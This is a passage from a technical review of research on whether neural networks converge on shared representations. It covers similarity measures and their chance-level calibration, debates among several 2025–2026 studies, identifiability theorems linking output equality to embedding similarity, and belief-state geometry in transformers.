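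After one pass through the training data, the predictors were usually less alike than the vision networks that supplied their inputs. By the tenth pass they had often become more alike again, especially when those networks were transformers. Their similarity was therefore not simply carried over from their inputs. In runs of up to 50 passes, similarity rose, fell or stayed level, depending on the model and the task.

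Predictors that took input from ResNet, the only convolutional network, remained very dissimilar to the rest. The researchers attribute this to architecture. But the ResNet version was also a much worse planner, succeeding in 26% of trials on the pushing task compared with 90% for the best version, so the dissimilarity could reflect weaker features, whatever the cause of the weakness.

Stitching results were also mixed. The researchers used small trained networks to connect the early layers of one predictor to the late layers of another, then used the combined predictor to plan actions. In the maze, every combination succeeded in 72% to 90% of trials. In a task with a wall to get around, success ranged from zero to 64%. The worst combinations used early layers from the predictor fed by MAE, a network trained to fill in hidden patches, although that predictor's late layers worked moderately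 well with the other predictors' early layers. Two predictors with the same architecture and form of objective can therefore work when stitched in one order but fail when the order is reversed.

### Models of brain recordings, and brains

*The Platonic Brain* (Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 models of electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. The models came from five families that differed in architecture, training data and objective, and were given recordings of six people watching three hours of a television comedy. The researchers scored each model by how well its representation predicted standard signal properties, such as the power in each frequency band. Within each family, models with higher scores were more similar to models from other families, as measured by both nearest neighbours and CKA. The number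 of parameters did not consistently predict which models scored higher.

The EEG study compared its models with vision and language models that processed the same scenes. Better EEG models had higher CKA with language models, but nearest-neighbour similarity showed no consistent trend. In the galaxy study, nearest-neighbour similarity showed the trend and CKA did not. The two studies therefore support convergence at different scales, global for EEG and local for galaxies. The EEG result comes from only 14 models, six people and one dataset, so it could easily change.

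Both studies also define capability in a way that helps produce the correlation. If a linear readout can recover the same few quantities from two representations, the representations already have something in common. When Borrell and colleagues removed the directions that carried mass, distance and star formation from pairs of models, similarity fell every time, but removing random directions had no such effect. The models do share this physical information, but a trend measured this way gives little indication of whether they share anything else.

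Huh and colleagues also count the resemblance between networks and brains as evidence of convergence. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 studies that compared language models with brain scans, 22 of which tested how well a linear map from a model's activations predicts the scan. Several found that larger models predict better, and one found that the improvement follows the logarithm of model size. But when Lin and co-authors compared trained models with untrained ones of the same shape, the advantage of size shrank or even reversed. Larger models have longer activation vectors, which give a linear map more features to fit the scan with, even without training. Hosseini and co-authors found that models trained on 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear, predicted brain activity almost as well as models trained on billions, and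 that further gains in next-word prediction did not improve the match.

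## How much of the convergence survives stricter measurement?

Larger models usually have wider layers and more of them, and either property can raise the similarity score of two networks that have nothing in common. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) quantified these effects and corrected for them when comparing vision and language models. Three later studies tested the remaining agreement in other ways and reached different conclusions about what it consists of.

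### Chance similarity in wide layers

Suppose two layers have d units each, and their activations on n inputs are unrelated random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Linear CKA divides ‖YᵀX‖² by ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖. The numerator measures how the two layers are related, so one might expect a score near zero. It comes out higher:

1. YᵀX has d² entries, each a sum of n products of unrelated numbers. Positive and negative products cancel only partly, so the square of an entry averages n − 1 (the 1 comes from centring the columns). The numerator therefore averages d²(n − 1).
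2. XᵀX has d diagonal entries of about n − 1. If d is much smaller than n, these dominate, and ‖XᵀX‖ is about (n − 1)√d. The same holds for YᵀY, so the denominator is about d(n − 1)².
3. The ratio, which is the score expected by chance, is about d / (n − 1).

In wider layers the off-diagonal entries of XᵀX also contribute, and the same calculation gives roughly d / (n + d), which approaches 1 as d grows. Random high-dimensional vectors are nearly perpendicular to each other and nearly equal in length, so any two sets of them have almost the same kernel, whatever the inputs were.

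The mutual nearest-neighbour score behaves differently. If the networks are unrelated, each of an input's k neighbours in the first network has a chance of k / (n − 1) of being among its k neighbours in the second. The expected score is therefore k / (n − 1), and the number of units does not enter into it. With 1,024 inputs and k = 10, the chance scores are:

| Units per layer | Linear CKA | Mutual nearest neighbours |
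|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.01 |

Real layers have lower CKA baselines than this because their activations vary mostly along a few directions. *From Plato to Aristotle* gives an exact formula for the average CKA under random pairing, √(P_X · P_Y) / (n − 1), where P is the participation ratio, which measures how many directions carry most of the variance. If almost all the variance in a 4,096-unit layer lies along one direction, its participation ratio is near 1 and its baseline is tiny.

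Width also inflates CKA when the networks share a signal. Gröger and colleagues prove this for networks whose activations mix a shared signal with noise specific to each network. With the number of inputs fixed, measured CKA approaches 1 as the layers widen, however weak the shared signal is. Procrustes similarity has a similar bias, but the chance level of RSA stays near zero.

### The best of many layer pairs

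Huh and colleagues score two models by their best-matching pair of layers, one from each model, and deeper models have more pairs. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs, while a 32-layer and a 40-layer network have 1,280. If the scores that pairs get by chance were independent and normally distributed, the best of 144 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 1,280 about 3.3. Deeper models would therefore look more alike even if their layers had nothing in common.

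Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real inflation is smaller than it would be if the layer pairs were independent. Gröger and colleagues prove, without assuming independence, that the inflation grows at most with the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs. The effects of depth and width also compound, since a deep network with wide layers offers many pairs that each have a high chance score.

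### Calibration by shuffling

Their correction estimates the chance score from the networks themselves. For a vision model and a language model it works as follows:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest.
2. Shuffle the captions, so that each picture now has a random caption. Use the same shuffle at every layer of the language model.
3. Recompute the score for every pair of layers and again keep the highest.
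4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with 200 to 500 different shuffles.
5. Put the real score and the shuffled scores in one list, sort it, and take the value 95% of the way up as the threshold τ. With 500 shuffles, this is the 476th of 501 values.
6. Convert the real score s into a calibrated score, max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ)).

Shuffling breaks only the link between each picture and its caption, leaving the width, depth and internal geometry of both networks unchanged. Calibration sets scores below the threshold to 0 and keeps a perfect score at 1, so a raw score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20. If the networks are unrelated, the calibrated score exceeds zero at most 5% of the time. This guarantee assumes that the inputs are interchangeable, so grouped inputs, such as several frames of one video, need restricted shuffles.

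### Results for 204 pairs of models

Gröger and colleagues applied the procedure to 12 language models and 17 vision models, on the same 1,024 Wikipedia images and captions that Huh and colleagues had used. For each measure, they correlated the similarity score with the language model's rank in capability:

| Measure | Correlation before calibration | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
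| Unbiased CKA, which subtracts the width effect by formula | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (48 of the pairs) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The correction leaves the neighbour trend almost unchanged, but the trends in the global measures weaken or vanish. The linear CKA trend weakens but is still moderate, with a correlation of 0.45. All 204 pairs scored above chance on both kinds of measure, so the correction removes much of the evidence for global convergence but leaves some global similarity.

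The Aristotelian representation hypothesis, named after Aristotle's account of relations in the *Categories*, holds that networks are converging on shared local neighbourhood relationships. It is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis, because networks that agree on all distances must agree on neighbours, but networks can agree on neighbours without agreeing on all distances. Comparisons between video encoders and language models showed the same pattern, although the trend was clear only for the larger video encoders.

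The hypothesis covers which inputs are neighbours but not how close they are. To test closeness, Gröger and colleagues used a version of CKA with a kernel so narrow that only very close points register, and found no agreement above chance for most pairs of models. This is weak evidence that the distances differ, because the kernel leaves almost nothing to compare. The vectors have length 1, and in one of the vision models an image and its nearest neighbour in this dataset have an average cosine similarity of 0.80. The kernel gives two points that far apart a value of about 2 × 10⁻⁹. Tests with wider kernels did show agreement, but it did not rise steadily with scale.

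### Can calibration hide a real trend?

*From Plato to Aristotle* objects to combining calibration with a maximum over layers. The layer pair with the highest chance score sets the threshold, and it need not be the pair with the highest real score. One layer with a large participation ratio can therefore raise the threshold for the whole network. Suppose a small model has a best CKA of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.20, and a large one has 0.55 and 0.35. Their calibrated scores are 0.38 and 0.31, so the large model scores lower after calibration despite its higher raw score.

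The paper finds this pattern in several model families. Calibration changed the rank correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85 for LLaMA-1, from 0.89 to −0.02 for BLOOMZ and from 0.88 to 0.18 for OpenLLaMA. In the Pythia family, where raw CKA rose faster than the threshold, it fell only from 0.93 to 0.89. When the researchers instead fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the trend in CKA kept its direction after calibration in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

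The objection is plausible but not conclusive. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA trends are based on only three model sizes each, too few for statistical significance. The researchers had also predicted that calibrating each layer pair before taking the maximum would preserve the LLaMA-1 trend, but it reversed to −0.88. The explanation also does not fit unbiased CKA, whose chance score is zero at every layer. Calibration moved the CKA trend by at most 0.06 within each family, yet Gröger and colleagues saw it fall from 0.65 to −0.01 across models from several families.

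Preprocessing affects the neighbour score as well as CKA. Huh and colleagues clip extreme activations before scaling each vector to length 1. With clipping, the similarity between BLOOMZ models and vision models at mid depth rises with model size, with correlations of 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for the neighbour score. Without clipping, the correlations are −1.00 and −0.92. At least in this family, a few extreme activations determine whether larger models look more or less like vision models.

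### Larger sets of candidate neighbours

Koepke and colleagues argue that two networks can agree on nearest neighbours in a small dataset because it contains no closer matches. In a set of 1,024 varied images, the ten nearest neighbours of a car may be the other vehicles. In a set of millions, a vision model may match the car to one in the same pose, while a language model matches it to a caption about the same make of car, so the two models disagree even though both matches are reasonable.

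They kept the 1,024 original pairs as queries and enlarged the gallery, the set from which the neighbours come, to one million Wikipedia pairs and then to 15 million pairs from the web. They also removed near-duplicates. The main comparison was between the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA:

| Comparison | 1,024 items | 15 million items |
|---|---|---|
| Vision and language, k = 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |
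| Vision and language, k = 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |

Pairs of models with the same modality held up much better. Two sizes of OpenLLaMA, or DINOv2 and CLIP's image encoder, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the enlarged galleries, so a larger gallery does not force every score down. The cross-modal score of 0.008 is still thousands of times higher than chance. But Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at every level of detail, and here more than 99% of the neighbours differ. Most of the remaining matches were near-duplicates the filter had missed.

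Agreement stayed stable as the gallery grew when k was kept at 1% of the items, which means comparing neighbourhoods of 10,000 in a gallery of a million. At that size, stronger language models still aligned better with DINOv2 for k = 10,000, but no longer did for k = 10.

Koepke and colleagues interpret the Aristotelian result on this basis. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so a neighbourhood that Gröger and colleagues call local is about as broad as a general category of object. They therefore see the "local" agreement that survives calibration and the "global" agreement that fades as "different views of the same coarse overlap".

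*From Plato to Aristotle* repeated the test with smaller galleries of 256 to 16,384 images and measured how fast agreement fell as the gallery grew. Each doubling removed about a third of the agreement between vision and language models, about 14% of that between two vision models, and almost none of that between copies of one small language model trained from different seeds. Agreement between unrelated networks would halve with each doubling. The paper attributes the collapse at least partly to scale, because the ten nearest neighbours in a bigger gallery lie closer to the query and so test finer detail. Koepke and colleagues interpret their own test the same way. The low score at 15 million items and the higher one at 1,024 can both be right, since they measure agreement at different levels of detail.

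The neighbour score has another weakness in realistic data, where one picture has many valid captions. When Koepke and colleagues added more captions per image, or more images per caption, the score fell even when they counted any caption of the right image as a match. They treat this as a fault of the measure, because a difference in how densely the two sets are packed can lower the score just as disagreement can.

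### Newer models and longer captions

Huh and colleagues' hypothesis predicts that alignment will keep rising as language models improve. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models in the original setup. They fitted a line to the original models and used it to predict the alignment of newer models, defined as those that beat the strongest original model on at least one benchmark.

On four tests of reasoning and knowledge (ARC, GSM8K, MMLU and LogiQA2), the newer models did not follow the line, and their alignment levelled out. The predictions had R² values between −1.75 and −0.58, where 1 is perfect and a negative value is worse than guessing the newer models' average. Leaving out models with extra training for instructions or reasoning made the fit even worse. On HellaSwag and Wikitext, which are closer to next-word prediction, the line still had some predictive value, with R² of 0.30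 and 0.49.

A language model's alignment with images therefore seems to track how well it predicts text more closely than how well it reasons. Using a fixed vision model can also cap the score. The scores levelled off with all four sizes of DINOv2, but nobody has yet scaled up recent language and vision models together.

Short captions may also limit the alignment between vision and language models, since Huh and colleagues found that it rose with caption length. Koepke and colleagues extended this test to descriptions of up to 500 words, which the language model Gemini wrote for ImageNet photographs. As a ceiling, they used the alignment between two good models of the same modality. Cross-modal alignment rose at first but stalled at 100 to 250 words, well below the ceiling. Language models' representations remained aligned with each other at every caption length, so the longer texts had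 not become too hard to represent consistently.

The size of the remaining gap depends on the measure. Cross-modal agreement reached 83–92% of the vision ceiling on CKA but only 51–58% on RSA, which gives weight to the order of all the distances. RSA was 0.75 with only the three strongest directions of each representation and 0.55 with all of them. This fits the researchers' view that the two modalities share a coarse layout but organise the details differently.

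That view fits less well with the result for single ImageNet classes, such as photographs of one breed of dog, where RSA reached 77–85% of the ceiling, a higher share than for all images together. Vision and language models therefore share much of the fine ordering within a category, even though an item's ten nearest neighbours among millions are rarely the same in both.

### Which items are related, and how far apart they are

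The neighbour score is local and ignores the size of distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on it. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) aims to separate these two differences. It distinguishes relational structure (which items are linked) from metric geometry (how far apart the linked items are).

Their global measure of relational structure uses the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects every item. One builds it by adding links from shortest to longest, skipping any between items that are already connected. A tree on 1,024 items has 1,023 links, and the score is the share of links two networks' trees have in common. On the same 204 pairs of models, this score survived calibration and generally rose with model size. Its rank correlation with the neighbour score was 0.968.

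You and colleagues then kept the shared links and gave each one a weight according to how well its length matched in the two networks:

w = exp(−|log(length in X / length in Y)| / t)

The lengths are relative to each network's own scale of distances, and a smaller t makes the test stricter. For lengths that differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 at t = 1, 0.39 at t = 0.1 and almost zero at t = 0.01. The table gives the share of the original agreement that remained on average:

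| Strictness | Neighbours (local) | Spanning tree (global) |
|---|---|---|
| t = 1 | 86% | 83% |
| t = 0.1 | 39% | 35% |
| t = 0.01 | 6% | 6% |

Some fall is inevitable because the weights can only shrink. The stronger evidence is that the rise with model size also flattened at both scales as the test became stricter. A set of 143 video–text pairs showed the same pattern. You et al. conclude that the important distinction is between relations and distances, and that relations converge globally as well as locally.

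*From Plato to Aristotle* disputes the global half of this conclusion. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and in the pairs studied, these links made up about 88% of those the two trees shared. A high correlation with the neighbour score is therefore expected, since both scores count mostly the same thing. Only the other links, which join separate clusters, carry global information. Networks shared more of them than chance would predict, but the study did not establish that this overlap grows with model size, so convergence of global relations remains unproven.

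The same paper also tests a suggestion by Gröger and colleagues that different training objectives stretch distances differently but preserve their order. If so, some rising curve should convert one network's distances into the other's. For 136 vision–language pairs, the best rising curve explained barely more of the mismatch than a straight line, with a median improvement of about 0.1 percentage points or less. The paired networks differ in the order of their distances as well as the sizes.

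### Ordering the criteria

According to *From Plato to Aristotle*, the studies seem to conflict largely because they apply tests of different strength to the same models. One criterion is stronger than another if every pair of networks that passes the first also passes the second. For exact agreement, the main criteria run from strongest to weakest:

| What must match | Where it appears |
|---|---|
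| All distances | the idealised networks in Huh and colleagues' mathematical argument |
| All distances, up to one overall scale | a CKA of 1 |
| The order of all distances | RSA with a perfect rank correlation |
| Each item's ranking of all the others | neighbour scores at every k |
| Each item's k nearest neighbours | the neighbour score at one k |

Having the same minimum spanning tree is a weaker criterion than having the same order of all distances, and it is independent of whether each item ranks the others the same way. Two networks can share every item's ranking and still have different trees, and networks with the same tree can have different neighbours. The criteria therefore can't all be placed in a single order from weakest to strictest, and they form what mathematicians call a lattice. The claim that networks share a model of reality requires agreement on the strictest criteria,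 but the best evidence for it comes from among the weaker ones.

Ordering the criteria by strictness is less helpful for imperfect scores. A CKA of exactly 1 would guarantee that two networks agree on nearest neighbours, but two unrelated networks with very wide layers can have a CKA close to 1 and a neighbour score at chance. A study also has to state its tolerance, the size of its gallery and how it chose the layers.

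All four studies accept that vision and language models share more structure than chance would produce. They also accept that, with the original models and preprocessing, agreement on neighbourhoods of about 1% of the items rises with capability. None of them finds that the two kinds of model are converging on the same distances. They disagree on three points:

| Question | Positions |
|---|---|
| What kind of structure do the models share? | Gröger and colleagues: local neighbourhoods. Koepke and colleagues: coarse categories. You and colleagues: relations at both scales. |
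| Does global structure converge? | Gröger and colleagues: little evidence after calibration. You and colleagues: relations do, distances much less. *From Plato to Aristotle*: still open. |
| Does the trend continue? | Koepke and colleagues: not for recent models on reasoning benchmarks. The other three studies rely on older language models. |

The first dispute is partly about wording, because 1% of a dataset is local compared with the whole dataset but coarse compared with ten items in 15 million. The second dispute matters more for explanations that attribute convergence to training objectives. If only neighbourhoods of about 1% of the dataset converge across modalities, a shared cause has to explain the broad groupings of inputs but not the arrangement of most individual items.

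## Do two networks that reach the optimum have to share a representation?

Trained networks' representations agree only in part, but the networks also stop short of the lowest loss their data allow. If reaching that loss required one particular representation, partial agreement could be a stage on the way to full agreement. Several theorems describe what networks must have in common at or near the optimum. They rest on different assumptions and differ in how much structure they show must be shared.

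### Contrastive learners and mutual information

Huh and colleagues support their hypothesis with a derivation about an idealised world of discrete events that occur in sequence. Each event produces an observation, such as a picture, a sound or a word. The same event always produces the same observation, and no other event produces it, so events and observations are in one-to-one correspondence (a bijection).

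A contrastive learner receives pairs of observations. Positive pairs come from nearby moments, and negative pairs from unrelated ones. The learner has to tell them apart using only the inner product of the two observations' vectors. It does best when the inner product tracks the logarithm of the odds that the pair is positive, which works out as

⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + c

P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur near each other, and c is a constant. The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information of a and b. It is zero if they occur together as often as they would by chance, and positive if they do so more often. Huh and colleagues also assume that the world is smooth enough for some set of vectors to have exactly these inner products.

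Suppose flying bats make up 1% of observations, baseball bats 1% and caves 2%. By chance, 0.02% of pairs would combine a flying bat with a cave, but suppose 0.2% actually do. Their pointwise mutual information is the natural logarithm of 10, or about 2.3. Baseball bats occur with caves exactly as often as chance predicts, so their pointwise mutual information is 0. A network trained on photographs reaches inner products of 2.3 and 0, plus its own constant. A network trained on text reaches the same values, plus its own constant, if every event has its own word, because relabelling events leaves their probabilities unchanged. The constants cancel in the distances between representations, so both networks have the same distances.

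But English uses "bat" for both. The word makes up 2% of observations and occurs with "cave" in 0.22% of pairs, compared with 0.04% by chance, and the natural log of that ratio is 1.7. The language network has one value where the vision network has two, although both have reached the optimum for their own data. Real captions also give many different scenes the same description.

Even in the idealised world, the objective requires only that similarity equal mutual information, and the data determine the values. The derivation therefore supports the weak claim, in which objective and data act together. It also assumes that every network has a contrastive objective, so it does not show that different objectives lead to the same representation.

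### Equal outputs and the final embedding

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved a result that applies to many language models and classifiers. It covers any model of the form

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y′. In a language model, x is the text so far and y is a possible next token. The embedding f(x) is the last activation vector before the prediction, a list of M numbers. The unembedding g(y) is another list of M numbers, one list for each token. The larger the inner product of the two, the more probable the token. GPT-2, GPT-3, the masked-word model BERT and ordinary image classifiers can all take this form.

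The theorem also requires diversity, meaning that the differences between unembeddings must span all M dimensions. This takes at least M + 1 possible outputs. GPT-2 has more than enough, with about 50,000 tokens and an embedding of roughly a thousand dimensions. A classifier with ten classes can meet the condition only if its embedding has nine dimensions or fewer.

Suppose two such models have embeddings of the same length and give every output the same probability for every input. Then a single invertible matrix A turns one embedding into the other, so that f′(x) = A f(x) for all x. The proof is short:

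1. For any two outputs y₁ and y₂, both models give the same ratio p(y₁ | x) / p(y₂ | x).
2. The sum in the denominator cancels from the ratio, and taking logarithms leaves f′(x)·(g′(y₁) − g′(y₂)) = f(x)·(g(y₁) − g(y₂)).
3. Choose M pairs of outputs whose differences are linearly independent in both models, and put these differences into the columns of matrices L and L′. The M equations become L′ᵀ f′(x) = Lᵀ f(x).
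4. Both matrices are invertible, so f′(x) = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹ Lᵀ f(x).

These models are usually trained with cross-entropy loss, which penalises a model for giving low probability to the correct output. With unlimited data, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true ones. If the model form can express those probabilities, any two networks at the optimum have equal outputs, and their embeddings are linearly related.

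This fixes less geometry than the mutual-information result, because an invertible linear map can greatly change the distances between inputs, as the five-input example showed. In Huh and colleagues' learner, the same function produces both vectors in a pair, so stretching it changes the inner products. Here, f and g are separate functions, so training can stretch f along some direction, shrink g along the same direction, and leave every output unchanged. The two networks must still share whatever a linear readout can recover.

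The theorem also covers only the final embedding. The networks may have different architectures and any number of earlier layers, which the proof does not constrain. Huh and colleagues' alignment scores can come from layers at any depth, so the theorem cannot directly explain them. Extending it to earlier layers remains an open problem.

Roeder and colleagues found that representations came closer to this linear relation as networks and datasets grew and as training progressed. But separately trained networks almost never have exactly equal outputs, so the theorem helps to explain real networks only if nearly equal outputs imply nearly linear relations.

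### Nearly equal outputs

The usual measure of the difference between two models' outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p, p′) = Σ p(y | x) log [p(y | x) / p′(y | x)]

averaged over inputs. It is zero when the outputs match. If the data follow p, it equals the extra cross-entropy loss of the model p′, so it measures how far p′ is from the optimum.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that a small KL divergence guarantees very little about embeddings. However small a value one chooses, two models exist whose divergence is below it and whose embeddings are far from linearly related. In two dimensions, the construction works like this:

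1. Place the labels' unembeddings around a circle of radius ρ. Put each input's embedding in a cluster close to the direction of its correct label.
2. Build a second model by shuffling the labels' positions on the circle. Move each cluster with its label, so that every embedding keeps its length and its angle to the correct label.
3. Increase ρ in both models and leave the embeddings alone. The correct label's inner product pulls further ahead of the others, and both models give that label a probability closer to 1.

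The outputs become almost identical, but the clusters are still in a different order around the circle. An invertible linear map of the plane can only preserve or reverse that order. In a simulation, raising ρ from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation between the embeddings never rose above 0.001.

KL divergence can be small even when two models differ greatly on the unlikely labels, because it weights each label by its probability. Suppose one model gives a photograph of a truck the probabilities 0.9989 for truck, 0.0010 for ship and 0.0001 for horse, and another model swaps the last two. Their divergence is only about 0.002. If both small probabilities are a hundred times smaller, the divergence is also about a hundred times smaller, but the ratio between them is still ten to one, so the models disagree just as strongly about whether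 a truck is more like a ship or a horse.

The same construction gives two classifiers whose training loss is arbitrarily close to zero but whose embeddings are not linearly related. When every training input has exactly one correct label, no network with finite weights reaches zero loss. Training can therefore keep approaching the optimum without reaching it, and getting closer does not necessarily bring the two networks' embeddings closer together.

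The counterexample leaves some similarity intact. If each cluster moves as a block, every input keeps the same neighbours within its cluster. A nearest-neighbour score could therefore stay near 1 while canonical correlation is near 0.

Nielsen and colleagues also looked for this behaviour in trained networks. They repeatedly trained an image classifier with a two-dimensional embedding on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In one run the truck cluster lay between automobiles and ships, and in another between automobiles and horses. The two runs had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but a mean canonical correlation of 0.55.

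This is weaker evidence than the theorem might suggest. The KL divergence between the two runs was about 1.13, so their outputs were not close, and the result shows only that networks can perform equally well with different embeddings. With ten classes in a plane, each cluster also has room for few neighbours, which forces choices that a higher-dimensional embedding would avoid. Trucks and automobiles were adjacent in every run, so part of the arrangement did recur.

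### Distances that do guarantee similarity

A stronger guarantee needs a distance that gives weight to unlikely outputs. The 2025 paper defines one from log-probabilities. For each label, it rescales the two models' log-probabilities and measures how much the gap between them varies across inputs. It does the same for each input across labels, and the distance is essentially the largest of these variations. If the distance is ε and the embeddings have M dimensions, their dissimilarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2Mε. The bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for two dimensions and 0.0005 for a thousand. The two CIFAR-10 runs were about 1.55 apart, too far for the bound to limit their dissimilarity.

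Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, use a simpler distance. A logit is the inner product f(x)·g(y) before the exponential turns it into a probability. Let u(x) be the list of a model's logits for input x, shifted to average zero. Then

d² = average over x of ‖u(x) − u′(x)‖²

mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d² / (Mμ)

where μ is the variance of the logits along the weakest of the M directions in which they vary. With M = 50, μ = 0.1 and d² = 0.5, the correlation is at least 0.9. If the weakest direction has a variance of only 0.01, the bound drops to 0 and guarantees nothing. Networks that barely use some of their dimensions can therefore have similar logits and still differ in those dimensions.

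A small KL divergence implies a small logit distance only if no output's probability falls below some floor τ. In that case

d² ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) · KL

In the truck example, τ is 0.0001 and the bound is about 7,000, but d² is actually 10.6. In a language model with 50,000 tokens, τ cannot exceed 1/50,000, so the factor multiplying the KL divergence is at least 23 million. Since the bound's dependence on τ is nearly the best possible, a better proof would not make the bound useful.

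The same paper tests the practical effect with distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher. One dataset, SUB, contains synthetic pictures of 33 kinds of bird, each with an attribute such as a crest colour. The researchers trained the teacher on both kinds of label. They then trained students on the teacher's outputs and tested whether a linear classifier could read the attribute from each student's embedding:

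| Network | Accuracy on bird kind | Accuracy on attribute | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | – |
| Student trained on KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Student trained on absolute logit differences | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Student trained on squared logit differences | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

All three training objectives have the same optimum, since a student that copies the teacher exactly minimises each of them. The students also had the teacher's architecture. Short of the optimum, the choice of objective still made a large difference to the embeddings and almost none to the accuracy on bird kinds. However, the students trained on logits ended up closer to the teacher in KL divergence than the student trained to minimise it. The KL student had therefore not fully achieved its own objective, which may explain part of its poor performance.

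Other researchers find strong linear similarity between networks trained with cross-entropy. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that this similarity may come from something other than closeness to the optimum, such as what happens early in training. In their 2025 experiments on an artificial classification task, wider networks learned more similar embeddings, with less variation between seeds.

### Geometry predicted from the data

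Linear identifiability concerns whether two embeddings match, but does not specify what either looks like. Other work predicts the shape of a representation before anyone examines the network.

It starts from hidden Markov models. Such a model moves between hidden states and emits a token with each move. In the Zero-One-Random process, for example, three states take turns: S₀ emits 0, S₁ emits 1 and S_R emits a random bit. Somebody who begins reading in the middle of the sequence has to work out the current state from the tokens. The belief state is the list of probabilities that an ideal reader would assign to the hidden states. After token x, the belief η becomes

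η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**)

The matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ contains the probability of emitting x while moving from each state to each other state. The denominator, in which **1** is a column of ones, makes the new probabilities add up to 1. For the example, the formula gives:

| Tokens seen | Belief in S₀, S₁, S_R | Chance that the next token is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| none | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | ½ |
| 1 | ⅓, 0, ⅔ | ⅔ |
| 1, 0 | ½, ½, 0 | ½ |
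| 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | ½ |

The last two histories give the same odds for the next token but not for the one after it, which is certain to be 0 after the history 0, 1 but has a ¾ probability of being 1 after 1, 0. A predictor that treated these histories as the same would do worse one step later. According to *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), several fields independently developed this idea of the smallest summary of the past that still predicts the future.

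Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be plotted as a point in a triangle, so the process determines a pattern of points. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, computed such patterns and looked for them in small transformers trained to predict the next token. For a three-state process called Mess3, the predicted pattern is a fractal. They fitted a linear map from the 64 activations at the end of the network to the triangle, and the fractal appeared. It emerged gradually during training. When they paired inputs with the wrong belief states, the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

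Mess3 cannot show that the network represents more than the next token. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) notes that its belief states and next-token probabilities are linearly equivalent, so a linear map that recovers one from the network's activations can also recover the other. A better test is a second process, which emits two random bits and then a third that depends on whether the first two differ. Many of its 36 belief states give the same odds for the next token. Distances in the network's representation matched distances between belief states with an R² of 0.95, but matched distances between next-token probabilities with an R² of only 0.31. This pattern appeared only when the researchers combined the activations of all layers. The final layer needs only enough information to predict the next token, so it can lose distinctions that matter for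 predicting later ones.

A network can reach the optimum without this geometry. A recurrent network carries one state forward from token to token, and a theorem by Shalizi and Crutchfield implies that, at the optimum, this state must contain everything in the past that helps predict the future. A transformer can look back at earlier tokens, and Shai and colleagues offer the corresponding statement for transformers only as a hypothesis. Networks with this information can still arrange it differently. In 2024, Rick Goldstein chose a transformer's weights by hand so that it solved the three-bit task perfectly, but its belief states were not linearly represented. Whether a trained network has the geometry therefore depends on which solution training finds.

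Training seems to produce the predicted geometry of belief states in very different architectures. In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) compared transformers with three kinds of recurrent network on Mess3 and two other processes. No hidden Markov model with finitely many states can generate those two, but they have compact descriptions in the mathematics of quantum theory and its generalisations. In transformers and in LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, the angles between belief states matched the predicted angles with an R² of at least 0.99. Untrained networks fitted poorly. They measured these angles after fitting a linear map to each network, so the networks agree up to such a map, but the distances between their activations could still differ.

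The prediction also depends on choosing the right description of the data, since infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same sequences. Riechers and Elliott (2025), in *Identifiability and minimality bounds of quantum and post-quantum models*, address this by converting any two models of a process to one canonical form. All these experiments used next-token prediction as the objective, but the shape of the representation changed with the process that generated the data. Someone who knew only the objective could predict that a network would track information that helps predict future tokens, but would need the data to predict whether the representation would form a triangle or a fractal.

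### What the data and the task leave open

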